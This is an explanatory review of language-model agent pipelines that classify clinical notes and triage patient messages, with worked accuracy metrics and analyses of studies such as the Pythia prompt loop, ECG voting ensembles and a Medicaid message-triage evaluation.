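# Teams of language-model agents that classify and validate clinical data with little human review: how they fail and how they are overseen

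## What these pipelines do and how they are built

A clinical data pipeline turns records or messages from a health service into something that staff or software can act on, such as a label, a coded diagnosis or a place in a nurse's queue. Clerks, nurses and ordinary computer code have long shared this work. Since about 2024, developers have been giving parts of it to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each model, or each copy of one model, handles a step, and people check only some of the output.

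Suppose a patient who had a knee replaced four days ago writes through the hospital's portal, the website where patients see their results and contact staff. She asks whether her physiotherapy can move to Thursday and adds that her calf is swollen and sore. At intake, ordinary code matches the message to her chart. The next step is classification. *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal* describes a cancer clinic where the record system filters each message into one of two inboxes, for medical advice or for scheduling, and one nurse reads, triages and answers them. The knee patient's message belongs in both. A swollen calf soon after knee surgery can mean a blood clot in a deep vein, which needs attention the same day, but a classifier that goes by the opening request would send the message only to scheduling.

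If classification succeeds, the next step extracts the symptom and the time since surgery. Validation compares the surgery date with the chart. Enrichment adds linked facts, such as whether she takes a blood thinner. Finally, the pipeline writes an urgency label, and perhaps a draft reply, into the record system. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent mishandles a similar message late in the sequence. The patient reports a new symptom after an operation, and the agent drafts advice on adjusting medication but alerts nobody.

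Her surgeon's discharge note passes through the same stages. It records a left knee replacement, the blood thinner apixaban at 2.5 mg twice daily for 12 days, and a father who had a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) at 60. The pipeline classifies the document as a discharge summary, extracts the operation, drug, dose and family history, and checks that the dose is plausible. It then adds codes from a standard vocabulary and writes the result to the chart as structured data. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example, Infherno, which converts free-text notes into FHIR, a common format for exchanging health records, and validates terms against SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of clinical terms.

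Both pipelines use the same chart, so an extraction error can affect how later messages are handled. If the extraction step omits the patient's apixaban, the message pipeline will find no blood thinner when it looks her up four days later. If the step records her father's embolism as hers, any person or program that later reads the chart will start from a clotting history she does not have.

### Agents, handoffs and checks

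An agent is a language model that has a role, instructions and often tools, and produces output that another program, agent or person uses. Researchers define agents differently. Xu and colleagues, for example, exclude systems that answer a single question in a single pass, and require at least one further property, such as memory across steps or the use of outside tools. The orchestrator is the agent or code that decides which agent acts next and combines their outputs. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another's input.

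A handoff can include two kinds of test. A fixed check is ordinary code that gives the same result every time for the same input. A checking agent is a language model that criticises, verifies or scores another agent's output. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) describes both. MEDIC, which standardises the directions on prescriptions, has fixed rules that halt a suggestion when its parameters conflict. A chatbot for Hajj pilgrims has a second agent that compares medical statements with a fact-checking dataset. A fixed check will stop an apixaban dose of 25 mg every time, but it cannot tell whether an embolism mentioned in a note was the patient's or the father's unless someone wrote a rule for that. A checking agent can read the sentence about the father, but it can also misread it in the same way as the agent it is checking.

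Pipelines also differ in who decides the sequence of steps. In many, a programmer sets it in advance. Njei and colleagues describe a simulated emergency department in which four agents work in a set order. In others, an agent chooses its own next step and may search the chart, call another agent or try again. PRINCE, a system for preclinical drug data described in the same review, has a supervisor agent that directs specialised ones. Xu and colleagues think structured workflows are often enough for predictable tasks, and warn that each added stage brings new dependencies and new ways for errors to spread.

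Oversight depends a good deal on whether the path is fixed or chosen by an agent. On a fixed path, every record goes through the same checks, so an auditor can compare how different records were processed. An agent that chooses its own path may skip a check unless ordinary code runs that check on every result before it reaches the chart. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies and concluded that multi-agent designs are not inherently more reliable than single agents.

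### Counting right and wrong answers

Family-practice patients at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, sent 2.23 million requests for medical advice between 2018 and 2023, according to *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*. That is about 1,000 a day. Suppose clinicians would call 50 of one day's messages urgent, and an agent sorts the same messages as shown in this invented table. The agent is scored against the clinicians' answers, which are called the reference labels.

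| | Clinicians: urgent | Clinicians: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flags as urgent | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Agent does not flag | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- Prevalence is the share of all messages that are true cases: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the agent finds: 45 of 50, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the agent correctly leaves unflagged: 855 of 950, also 90%.
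- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flags that are right: 45 of 140, or 32%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged messages that are truly not urgent: 855 of 860, or 99.4%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which sits close to the lower of the two: here 0.47.
- Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Agent and clinicians agree on 90% of messages, but because both call most messages harmless, chance alone would produce 82.4%. Kappa is (0.900 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824), or 0.43, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

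Accuracy can be misleading when cases are rare. An agent that never flagged anything would agree with the clinicians on 95% of these messages, more than the agent in the table does, but would miss every urgent patient. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on prevalence. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, precision is 8% when 1% of messages are urgent and 69% when 20% are. A developer who tests on a collection with extra urgent messages will therefore report higher precision than the agent would achieve in an ordinary inbox. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, write more generally that a system's usefulness depends on prevalence, the threshold for raising a flag, the quality of the reference labels and the consequences of each kind of error.

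F1 is most common in extraction, where specificity can't be calculated because the facts an agent correctly left out can't be counted. Kappa also measures agreement between two clinicians. If they often disagree about what is urgent, an agent's high score against either one's labels is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

### How much people look at

In the heaviest form of review, a person approves every output before it takes effect. A nurse might approve each label, for example. Coverage, the share of cases the system handles without a person, is then zero, and the agent saves time only if approving a label is quicker than assigning one from scratch.

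Escalation means sending a case to a person under a stated rule. If the rule for the messages in the table is to escalate every message the agent flags, nurses read 140 messages and the other 860 are auto-accepted, meaning staff use the result without anyone having looked at it. Coverage, the share of messages auto-accepted, is 86%. All five urgent messages that the agent missed are among the 860, and each is a silent error, which is a wrong output that looks plausible and triggers no warning.

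A lighter arrangement is for people to audit only a random sample of the auto-accepted records afterwards. Audits estimate how often the system errs, but they come late for the patient concerned, and small samples can miss rare errors. A sample of 100 from the 860 records has a 54% chance of containing none of the five errors. Institutions can combine escalation with audits. They can also review nothing and learn of mistakes when the consequences affect a patient or clinician.

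How far to go down this scale depends on what an error costs. Fan and colleagues set out a standard formula, net benefit, for yes-or-no decisions such as triage:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × w

Here n is the number of cases, and w is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of one true find. For the messages in the table, nurses could read only the 140 flagged ones or all 1,000. Reading all of them finds five more urgent messages but adds 855 needless readings, so the two policies break even at w = 1/171. On these numbers, a hospital that would rather have a nurse read 171 non-urgent messages than miss one urgent one should have nurses read everything. The same agent could be good enough for sorting address-change requests, where a miss does less harm.

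Most published systems keep substantial human review. Xu and colleagues found that the systems they reviewed consistently required human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions, usually by separating the recommendation from its authorisation and execution. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, likewise want agents to gather and prepare information while clinicians make the decisions. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, describes human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, not a capability of the agent, which implies that people must be assigned to provide it.

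### Why institutions want less review

This work is difficult to staff. The average US oncologist received 127.4 inbox messages a week in 2019 and 151.6 in 2022, according to *National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022*. Patients started only 13.4 of those 151.6, but their messages grew by 34%, faster than the total. Jug (2026), in *Contacts with Patients in Croatian Family Medicine Practices*, counted 2.7 times as many daily patient contacts in 2025 as in 2019. *The Role of Measurement in Identifying High-Intensity Secure Message Senders* points out that workflows, staffing and billing have generally not kept up with the growth in messages, and clinicians often clear their inboxes outside working hours.

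Passing the work to other staff helps only somewhat. A physician in *Qualitative Verification of Machine Learning-Based Burnout Predictors in Primary Care Physicians* said that medical assistants aren't always trained to triage patients' messages, so most messages come back to the doctor. Nurses in the cancer clinic complained about having to answer questions outside their scope of practice. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* covered a 2026 poll of executives at 120 US health systems. The chief executive of the research firm that ran the poll said the systems were taking up AI because of workforce constraints and financial pressure.

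Clinical notes take a long time to label by hand because someone has to read them. At two minutes per note, a trained person would need about 3,300 hours, or close to two working years, to label 100,000 notes, and may have to start again for a new research question.

The pipelines that produce these savings can also cause three kinds of harm, which appear at different speeds. A missed urgent message can hurt one patient within hours. A wrong label on a note may not hurt anyone directly, but it puts the wrong people into a study or disease registry, and a consistent error across thousands of notes can shift a result. A corrupted record lasts longest, because later clinicians and agents treat it as fact. Fan and colleagues warn that an early mistake can influence every later output while the final text still reads as fluent and coherent. They also cite evidence that model-written replies to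 patients occasionally contain content that could cause harm if sent unedited.

### Adoption and evidence

US hospitals have quickly adopted generative AI, which includes language models. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated from 2,203 hospitals' survey answers that 77% used it in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. About 45% used it to generate or suggest billing codes from the chart, and 42% to generate portal messages. These figures cover all generative tools and do not show how much of the output went unread.

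True agents were much rarer. In Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness*, a survey of US health executives published in January 2026, 43% said they were piloting or testing agents and 3% said they had them in live workflows. Microsoft sells such systems. *Why Hospitals Are Choosing Efficiency Over 'Agentic' AI Hype in 2025* (Pennic, 2025) reports that the research firm KLAS found only one user among the organisations it interviewed. Leaders who responded to a November 2025 survey considered unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes clinical settings, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*. Carta Healthcare, which released the survey, has a commercial interest in the subject.

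These numbers are becoming outdated. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Epic, the market leader in US hospital record systems, began letting its own agents and those that hospitals build perform tasks in other companies' software. In December the Duke Cancer Institute announced a voice agent for the nurse triage line at all eight of its sites. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a pilot had cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That figure measures workload, not safety, which depends on what happened to the callers who did not go straight to a nurse.

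Research on live use lags behind the products. Xu and colleagues sorted the studies in their survey by where the testing took place:

| Setting | Studies |
|---|---|
| Benchmark datasets | 103 |
| Simulation | 38 |
| Past clinical data | 30 |
| Supervised pilot in a clinic | 6 |
| Prospective study with real patients | 6 |

Pilots and prospective studies make up 12 of the 183, about 7%. Other reviews found much the same. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 20 studies that included no multi-centre prospective trial, and another of seven studies in which only one system had reached real patients. None of the nine systems in *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* had a prospective clinical deployment. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the field is young and the reviews partly count the same papers. The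 reviews also describe what researchers have validated, mostly with models that have since been replaced, so they do not establish the limits of what the models of December 2026 can do. But Fan and colleagues searched as late as July 2026 and still found mainly benchmarks, simulations, tests on past records and small expert evaluations.

The prototypes also lack parts that an unattended pipeline would need. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) scored 49 studies published up to June 2025. About 82% had a full multi-agent design, but about 92% included no way to start the system automatically when an event occurs, such as a message arriving. About 98% included no way to detect drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients, staff habits or document templates change.

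## Sorting clinical notes without a human in the loop

Sorting stored notes is a natural first task for agents because they can work through an archive without having to react to events as they happen. The agent reads a patient's notes and answers a fixed question with yes or no. In January 2026, Jiazi Tian and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, published a workflow that writes its own instructions and looks for cognitive concerns, such as memory trouble, confusion or a relative's worry. In TechTarget's *How a multi-agent AI system can help identify cognitive decline*, Lidia Moura, one of the researchers, calls it "a big cast-net screening tool", meant to find people who need a formal evaluation. Clinicians were not yet using it when Live Science published *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?*

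### How the loop works

At first, clinicians repeatedly adjusted the prompt, the model's written instructions. TechTarget reports that this was hard to scale and gave inconsistent results, so the team had five agents rewrite the prompt instead. All five run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, according to *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026) by CLAI, the research group behind the study.

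The group released the loop as free software called Pythia. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, set out its steps:

1. A specialist agent reads each record under the current prompt and answers yes or no.
2. The software compares the answers with clinicians' labels and computes sensitivity and specificity. If both have reached the user's targets, the loop stops.
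3. Otherwise an improver agent goes through the errors. One improver handles missed cases and explains what evidence the specialist overlooked. Another handles false alarms. If both scores are too low, the loop works on the misses first.
4. A summariser agent merges the critiques into a new prompt. There is one summariser for misses, which adds signs to look for, and one for false alarms, which adds exclusions.
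5. The specialist reads every record again. If F1 has dropped, the software goes back to the previous prompt and gives the summariser the failed one as an example to avoid.

The version Cagan and colleagues tested runs for at most seven rounds, then keeps the prompt with the best F1 on the development records.

The improvers and summarisers work only on the prompt. Once the prompt is final, the specialist sorts the notes alone, and no other agent checks its answers. Hossein Estiri, who leads the group, compares the agents to clinicians in a case conference, but unlike those clinicians, the agents do not confer about a patient. The loop also depends on people more than "autonomous" suggests, because an improver can identify wrong answers only if clinicians have already labelled every record. When a label is wrong, the improver criticises a correct answer, and that criticism can end up in the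 prompt.

### What happened on new patients

The researchers had more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients. They tuned the prompts on a refinement set in which half the patients had cognitive concerns, then tested the final prompt on a separate validation set from the same three years of notes. About a third of the patients in the validation set had cognitive concerns, as in ordinary care.

HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026) reports that the agents reached an F1 of 0.93 on the refinement set, compared with 0.87 for the expert-driven workflow. On the validation set, the agents scored 0.74 and the expert workflow scored 0.81. The agents' sensitivity fell from 0.91 to 0.62, and their specificity on the validation set was 0.98.

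A sensitivity of 0.62 and a specificity of 0.98 give these counts for 1,000 patients. The second column assumes a clinic where cognitive concerns are much rarer.

| Per 1,000 patients | 33% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 330 | 50 |
| Cases found | 205 | 31 |
| Cases missed | 125 | 19 |
| False alarms | 13 | 19 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94% | 62% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are true cases | 16% | 2% |

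CLAI's claim that clinicians can trust a flag because specificity is 98% holds at 33% prevalence, but at 5% prevalence nearly four flags in ten are wrong. The specificity is also uncertain. If the team split the 200 patients evenly, the validation set had about 67 people without cognitive concerns, so 98% specificity means one or two false alarms. With so few errors, the true specificity could be about 92%, which would make only 29% of flags right at 5% prevalence.

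The misses are the bigger problem for a tool meant to catch as many cases as possible. If people review only flagged patients, all 125 missed cases in the first column are errors that reviewers won't see.

A current model might well find more than 62% of the cases. But the drop between development and validation could recur even with a stronger model, because it may come from the procedure.

### Why sensitivity fell

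CLAI attributes the drop to a "prevalence shift" effect, since the share of true cases fell from 50% in one set to 33% in the other. This explanation can't be right as stated, because sensitivity is computed only among true cases, and adding people without cognitive concerns leaves it unchanged. The agent also can't react to prevalence, because it reads one patient at a time under a fixed prompt.

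Prevalence affects F1 through precision, but the effect here is small. A sensitivity of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.93 on a balanced set imply a specificity of about 0.95. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same on the validation set, F1 would have been about 0.91. The change in prevalence therefore explains roughly 0.02 of the 0.19 drop in the agents' F1.

Chance may have widened the gap, since the validation set had only about 33 true cases. With that many cases, a measured sensitivity of 62% is compatible with a true sensitivity between about 45% and 77%, which is still well below 91%.

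A more likely cause is that the kind of case changed along with the number. Whoever builds a balanced set has to choose patients, and may favour those with plainly documented problems. An ordinary sample has more patients whose only sign is a single entry or a passing remark. The error analysis in Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* fits this explanation. The system did well on full narratives but poorly when a concern appeared only in the problem list, the chart's list of diagnoses. It also failed to recognise some clinical indicators.

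The researchers told TechTarget that they expected lower sensitivity because the design is conservative. But the same prompt was just as conservative on the refinement set, where it found 91% of cases, so the design explains the lower sensitivity on the validation set only if those cases were harder to detect.

Overfitting, in which a prompt works better on the records used to develop it than on new ones, probably explains much of the rest. Both workflows were tested on the same validation patients, so a harder mix of cases should have hurt both, but the agents' F1 fell by 0.19 and the experts' by only 0.06. The loop also makes overfitting more likely, because each critique is about a particular refinement patient and the loop stops when the score on those patients is high enough.

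Cagan and colleagues saw this happen when they ran Pythia with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 400 notes, half for development and half for validation. They gave it only the name of a symptom to start from. For brain fog, which clinicians had marked in 3% of notes, validation sensitivity swung between 0 and 1 from one round to the next. In two rounds the specialist found no cases at all while its accuracy stayed at 95% or more. For all three symptoms, the last prompt did worse on validation notes than the first:

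| Symptom | Prevalence | F1, first round | F1, seventh round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

Cagan and colleagues then added a guiding agent, which redirected the loop whenever a round brought no improvement. With this agent, F1 for brain fog reached 0.47 on the development notes but fell to zero on the validation notes. A selector agent avoided this collapse by waiting until all seven rounds were over and picking the prompt with the best development score. It picked the first-round prompt for all three symptoms, so none of the six later rounds improved on the first round's development score. For brain fog, the second-round prompt would have scored 0.44 on the validation notes, but nothing in the development results indicated this.

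Prevalence matters in these experiments because a rare symptom gives the loop few examples to learn from. Only about six of the 200 validation notes mentioned brain fog. This explanation does not hold for Tian's workflow, whose refinement set had as many cases as non-cases.

The right remedy depends on why sensitivity fell. CLAI proposes adjusting the threshold for a flag, recalibrating for prevalence and weighting different errors differently. Recalibrating for a lower prevalence normally raises the amount of evidence a classifier needs to flag a patient, which would lower sensitivity further. Penalizing misses more heavily would help more, and so would a larger refinement set drawn from ordinary patients. *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records* describes a pipeline that prioritizes sensitivity. A small model, Med42-v2-8B,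 screens sections of up to 300 words using a prompt tuned to miss few cases, and GPT-4o, a larger commercial model from 2024, serves as the second stage.

Estiri advises each health system to customise the workflow to its patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: AI can flag cognitive decline in clinical notes nearly on par with humans*. Each system would then need its own labelled records, which would bring back some of the human work the workflow was supposed to remove.

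### When the label is wrong

Some of the system's apparent misses may have been correct. Tian and colleagues had the disputed records reread, and the system's answer was judged clinically correct in 7 of these 16 cases (44%). Live Science reports that clinical experts reread the records without knowing which answers came from the clinicians and which from the AI. Mass General Brigham mentions a single independent expert and gives a different figure, 58%, for all disagreements and not just misses.

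Fierce Healthcare reports that all 16 misses were in the validation set. If the patients were split evenly, that set would contain only about 13 misses, so the 16 probably include a few from the refinement set.

The researchers chose these cases in a way that favours the system. They reopened only records on which the agent and the original reviewer disagreed, so a second look could turn an apparent error into a success but could not reveal errors the two shared, such as a patient both had missed. Even if every reversal is right and the same share of reversals applies to the validation set, sensitivity there rises only to about 74%.

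Whether the agent's decisions were "clinically correct" also depends on which records they are judged against. The agent had only the notes, while the original reviewers had the complete medical record. Live Science reports that in many disputed cases the agent declined to flag a patient because the notes did not directly describe memory problems or confusion, even when a diagnosis of cognitive decline appeared elsewhere in the record. That is a defensible reading of the notes, but a hospital trying to find people with cognitive decline would still miss those patients.

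Other studies have found plain mistakes in reference labels. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, researchers used a single language model to find patients who lived in care facilities. They revised the prompt after studying the model's errors at the University of Maryland's hospitals, then tested it on notes from Johns Hopkins. There, 35 apparent false alarms turned out to be human labelling errors. At Maryland, 6 of the model's 21 false alarms involved senior independent living and retirement facilities, where the right answer depends on how one defines a care facility.

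A cognitive concern is harder to define than an address. Moura told Fierce Healthcare that even a 3.5-hour evaluation can leave doubt about what is happening to a patient. If trained readers would label some of the same notes differently, a gap of a few points between two workflows may reflect who labeled them. To show how often the labels were wrong, reviewers would have to reread both the agreements and the disagreements blind.

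### Seven models voting on heart reports

Tian's specialist has to answer yes or no even when the notes are ambiguous. Huang, Nezafati and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Powered Multiagent Ensemble for Mitigating Hallucination*, let their agents express doubt. Seven open models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, checked 623,566 electrocardiogram (ECG) reports in a public research database for atrial fibrillation or flutter, two related heart rhythm disorders. Each model read each report independently and voted "AF", "non-AF" or "uncertain". Reports were meant to go to a human reader if the vote came out "uncertain" or the models disagreed too much.

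On 600 reports that a physician had labelled, the label with the most votes from seven models was right 98% of the time. Requiring all seven to agree raised accuracy to 99% but sent 80 of the 600 reports to a person. The same rule sent a larger share, 39%, to review when the task was finding patients' employment status in clinical notes.

Of the test reports, 86.7% recorded fibrillation or flutter, so a program that always answered "AF" would have scored 86.7%, compared with 98% for the seven models together. GPT-4o alone scored 97.5%, classifying only three fewer reports correctly than the seven combined. Huang and colleagues argue that different models are very unlikely to invent the same falsehood independently, though models with similar training can share mistakes. All of these models have since been replaced.

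Huang and colleagues also report that the method cut about 6.8 person-years of work to two weeks of computing. Most of that saving came from an ordinary text filter, which ran before any model and labelled as negative the 555,401 reports that contained no term for fibrillation or flutter. The models read the other 68,165. At the estimate's rate of 250 reports a day, a cardiologist would need 273 days to read those, or a little over one working year.

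The filter is a fixed check that relies on cardiologists using the standard terms. Medical experts read 200 of the excluded reports and found no missed cases. That result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, or about 8,000 missed cases across all the excluded reports. The real number is probably far lower, because cardiologists who follow guidelines name the rhythm explicitly.

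### Debating specialists and condensed notes

Agents can also discuss a case before they answer. *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes* (Lee, Wang and Yang, 2025) tested this with Llama 3 70B on 420 hospital notes. A SOAP note has four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), what staff observe and measure (objective), the assessment and the plan. The agents saw only the first two, and the researchers chose notes where those parts left at least one diagnosis unstated. The task is therefore closer to diagnosis than to sorting notes by their stated content.

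A manager agent picks five medical specialties that suit the case and creates an agent for each. The five agents separately answer a question, such as whether the patient has sepsis. If at least four agree, their answer stands. If not, each reads the others' reasoning and may change its answer, for up to three rounds in all. The manager can then replace the team up to twice. If there is still no agreement, the manager decides by itself, so no case goes to a person.

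The team scored only slightly higher than a single agent. Averaged over heart failure, acute kidney injury and sepsis, F1 was 0.502 for the team and 0.493 for the single agent. A repeat of the experiment gave 0.484 and 0.472. The single agent's score changed by 0.021 between the two identical runs, about twice what the debate added. For heart failure, the team and the single agent each found 26 of 92 cases.

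The debates also gave little warning of mistakes. They ended after 1.06 to 1.21 rounds on average, and wrong answers took barely longer than right ones. In one case, the cardiologist agent correctly ruled out acute kidney injury because the patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, was falling. It then read the other agents' arguments and switched to the majority's wrong answer. In a false consensus like this, agreement does not come from independent checking of the evidence, and no disagreement remains to trigger escalation.

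The agents in *ClinNoteAgents* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) extract clinical and social risk factors from the notes of heart failure patients and condense the text, so that another model can predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. Chen, Qin and Chen (2026), in *From assistance to autonomy*, report that the agents were tested on 3,544 notes from 2,065 patients, 35% of whom were readmitted. The agents cut the text by 60% to 90% and kept the information that predicts readmission.

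Readmission is a recorded event, so this test avoids the disputes over labels that complicate the cognitive-concern study. But it is weak evidence that any one patient's extracted facts are right, because a prediction can be right despite many small errors in its inputs. For the facts themselves, Chen and colleagues cite a "conditional accuracy" above 90% for several vital signs. Such scores usually count only the values an agent returned, so they don't penalize an agent for skipping a blood pressure reading.

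## Triage of patient messages

A patient's message may describe something that is happening now, so there may be less time to correct an agent's mistake than there usually is with an archived note. Triage means deciding how urgent the message is, who should handle it and what that person should do. The knee patient's message about her swollen calf is urgent, should go to a clinician and may call for a scan that day. A pipeline can get one of these decisions right and another wrong, for example by labeling the message urgent but sending it to the scheduling desk, where the label does little good.

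Under-triage means recommending a less urgent action than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending a more urgent one. Over-triage wastes a nurse's time or sends someone to an emergency department unnecessarily, and enough of it makes urgent messages hard to find among the false alarms. But it puts the message in front of a person, who can correct the mistake. If the pipeline auto-accepts an under-triaged message, nobody looks at it until the patient gets worse or writes again.

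### Two thousand messages from Medicaid patients

In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could do this work without a physician. They used 2,000 messages written between January 2023 and November 2025 by 1,679 Medicaid patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio. Medicaid is the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers left out messages that were only about appointments, bills or refills, so every message contained a symptom, a complaint or a request about care.

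Three physicians read each message without seeing one another's labels or any AI output. They marked whether it contained a hazard, what kind (cardiac, obstetric or substance use, for example), and which of eight actions it called for, from self-care to emergency services. The majority label was used, and a senior physician decided cases without a majority. The three physicians agreed well on hazards (kappa 0.82). They found hazards in 165 messages (8.2%).

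Basu and colleagues set two targets in advance. For triage without a physician, a system had to reach at least 0.80 on both sensitivity and specificity. They based this on the trial behind the first autonomous diagnostic AI that US regulators authorised, which looks for diabetic eye disease and had a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.91. The other target, for systems whose flagged messages all go to a clinician, had minimum sensitivities starting at 0.80 but no minimum specificity. This second target is a weak test by itself, since a program that flagged every message would pass.

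### How single tools did

The researchers tested 13 tools. The table below lists ten, and the other three are the same language models with labelled examples added to the prompt. The controller, the hazard-category classifier and the action recommender belong to a decision support system already in use. The accuracy figures are calculated from the published counts.

| Tool | Messages flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
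|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 91% | 0.970 | 0.093 | 17% |
| Controller, reward setting | 91% | 0.933 | 0.088 | 16% |
| Sentence-meaning classifier | 29% | 0.424 | 0.724 | 70% |
| Action recommender | 22% | 0.424 | 0.802 | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 0.321 | 0.863 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 0.297 | 0.871 | 82% |
| Hazard-category classifier | 3% | 0.067 | 0.972 | 90% |
| Keyword rules | 2% | 0.061 | 0.983 | 91% |
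| Controller, sensitivity setting | 0.5% | 0.024 | 0.997 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.7% | 0.018 | 0.995 | 91% |

As in the invented example earlier, a program that flagged nothing would score higher on accuracy than any of the 13 tools, because it would be right on 91.75% of these messages. The two tools that found the most hazards had the lowest accuracy.

A tool can also reach high sensitivity just by flagging most messages. The word-frequency classifier flagged so many that picking the same number at random would have found about 91% of the hazards. Claude did better relative to chance, finding 30% of the hazards in the 14% of messages it flagged, but it missed 116 of the 165.

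Changing the thresholds would not have fixed the tools. For the six that give a score, the probability that a hazardous message scored higher than a harmless one was between 0.50 and 0.61, and guessing would give 0.50. For one version of the controller, the researchers had used separate messages to set a threshold for high sensitivity, but it found only 4 of the 165 hazards. They attribute the poor calibration to a difference between the two sets of messages, although both sets came from the same network and the same three years.

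The language models answered only yes or no, so there was no threshold to adjust. They were prompted to put safety first and lean towards escalation, yet Gemini flagged 13 of 2,000 messages. Basu and colleagues tried no other basic prompt, and all three models have since been replaced by newer ones, which might do much better. Each tool also had only a single message to work from, 28 words long on average, and couldn't ask the patient anything, which is a handicap when the message contains little information.

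### Scripted patients are easier

The same language models looked far better on 41 scenarios that physicians had written, 27 of them hazardous. When the prompt included eight similar messages with their labels, sensitivity rose on the scripted cases and fell or barely changed on the real ones:

| Model | Scripted | Scripted, with examples | Real | Real, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.815 | 1.000 | 0.297 | 0.218 |
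| GPT-5.5 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.321 | 0.261 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.296 | 0.741 | 0.018 | 0.024 |

A developer who tested only on the scripted cases would have concluded that two of these models find every hazard. This matters because most studies that train models on artificial clinical messages also test them on artificial ones (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026, *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*).

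Basu and colleagues suggest that the examples failed to help because real messages are full of colloquialisms, abbreviations and unstated context. Their measurements support only part of this. Real messages contained colloquialisms more often than the scripted scenarios (59% against 20%), and their reading level was about a school grade lower, but abbreviations and implicit references were more common in the scenarios. A more important reason may be that physicians who invent a hazard tend to write one that another physician would recognise at once, while a real patient may mention the worrying symptom in passing or only half describe it.

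Models can also do badly on scripted cases. Basu and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, triaged 60 scenarios written by clinicians. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies.

### Combining the tools

Several tools together might be good enough even if no single tool is, so the researchers tried 217 ensembles, which pool the tools' answers. Thirteen were voting rules, which flag a message when at least a set number of tools flag it, from one to all thirteen. Nearly all the rest averaged the tools' scores and applied different thresholds. Requiring at least three of the thirteen tools to flag a message gave the best balance of sensitivity (0.685) and specificity (0.575).

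The study also tested 156 cascades, in which one tool screens the messages and a second must confirm each flag, much like a pipeline with a checking agent. These cover every ordered pair of tools, but only 78 are distinct, because both tools must flag a message and their order doesn't change the result. The second tool can remove false alarms but can't recover a hazard that the first one missed. Putting the reward-setting controller in front of Claude gave scores of 0.297 and 0.874, almost exactly Claude's own, because the controller passes on nearly every message.

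Some pipelines accept a label without review when two models agree on it. That rule would have been dangerous here, because Claude and Gemini both labeled 116 of the 165 hazards as harmless. Using both models added almost nothing, since Claude flagged nearly every message that Gemini did.

The most elaborate combination, which followed published frameworks for health AI safety, had a safety prompt, a content filter, retrieved examples and a trained classifier that decided which messages reached Claude. The researchers assumed the filter would let every message through. Claude found 22% of the hazards when given examples, and a classifier that withheld some messages from it could only lower that figure. No single tool, ensemble, cascade or consensus rule reached 0.80 on both measures.

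### What nobody would read

The 0.80 sensitivity floor was met by 2,911 combinations of tool and threshold, which is unsurprising because there was no minimum specificity. Basu and colleagues propose two. One is the word-frequency classifier with a different threshold, which has a sensitivity of 0.855. The other sends a message to a clinician when two or more of the 13 tools flag it, and has a sensitivity of 0.939. The last three rows of the table are calculated from their counts.

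| Per 1,000 messages | Word-frequency classifier | Two or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| Messages clinicians read | 729 | 878 |
| Hazards found | 70.5 | 77.5 |
| Hazards missed | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| Messages nobody reads | 271 | 122 |
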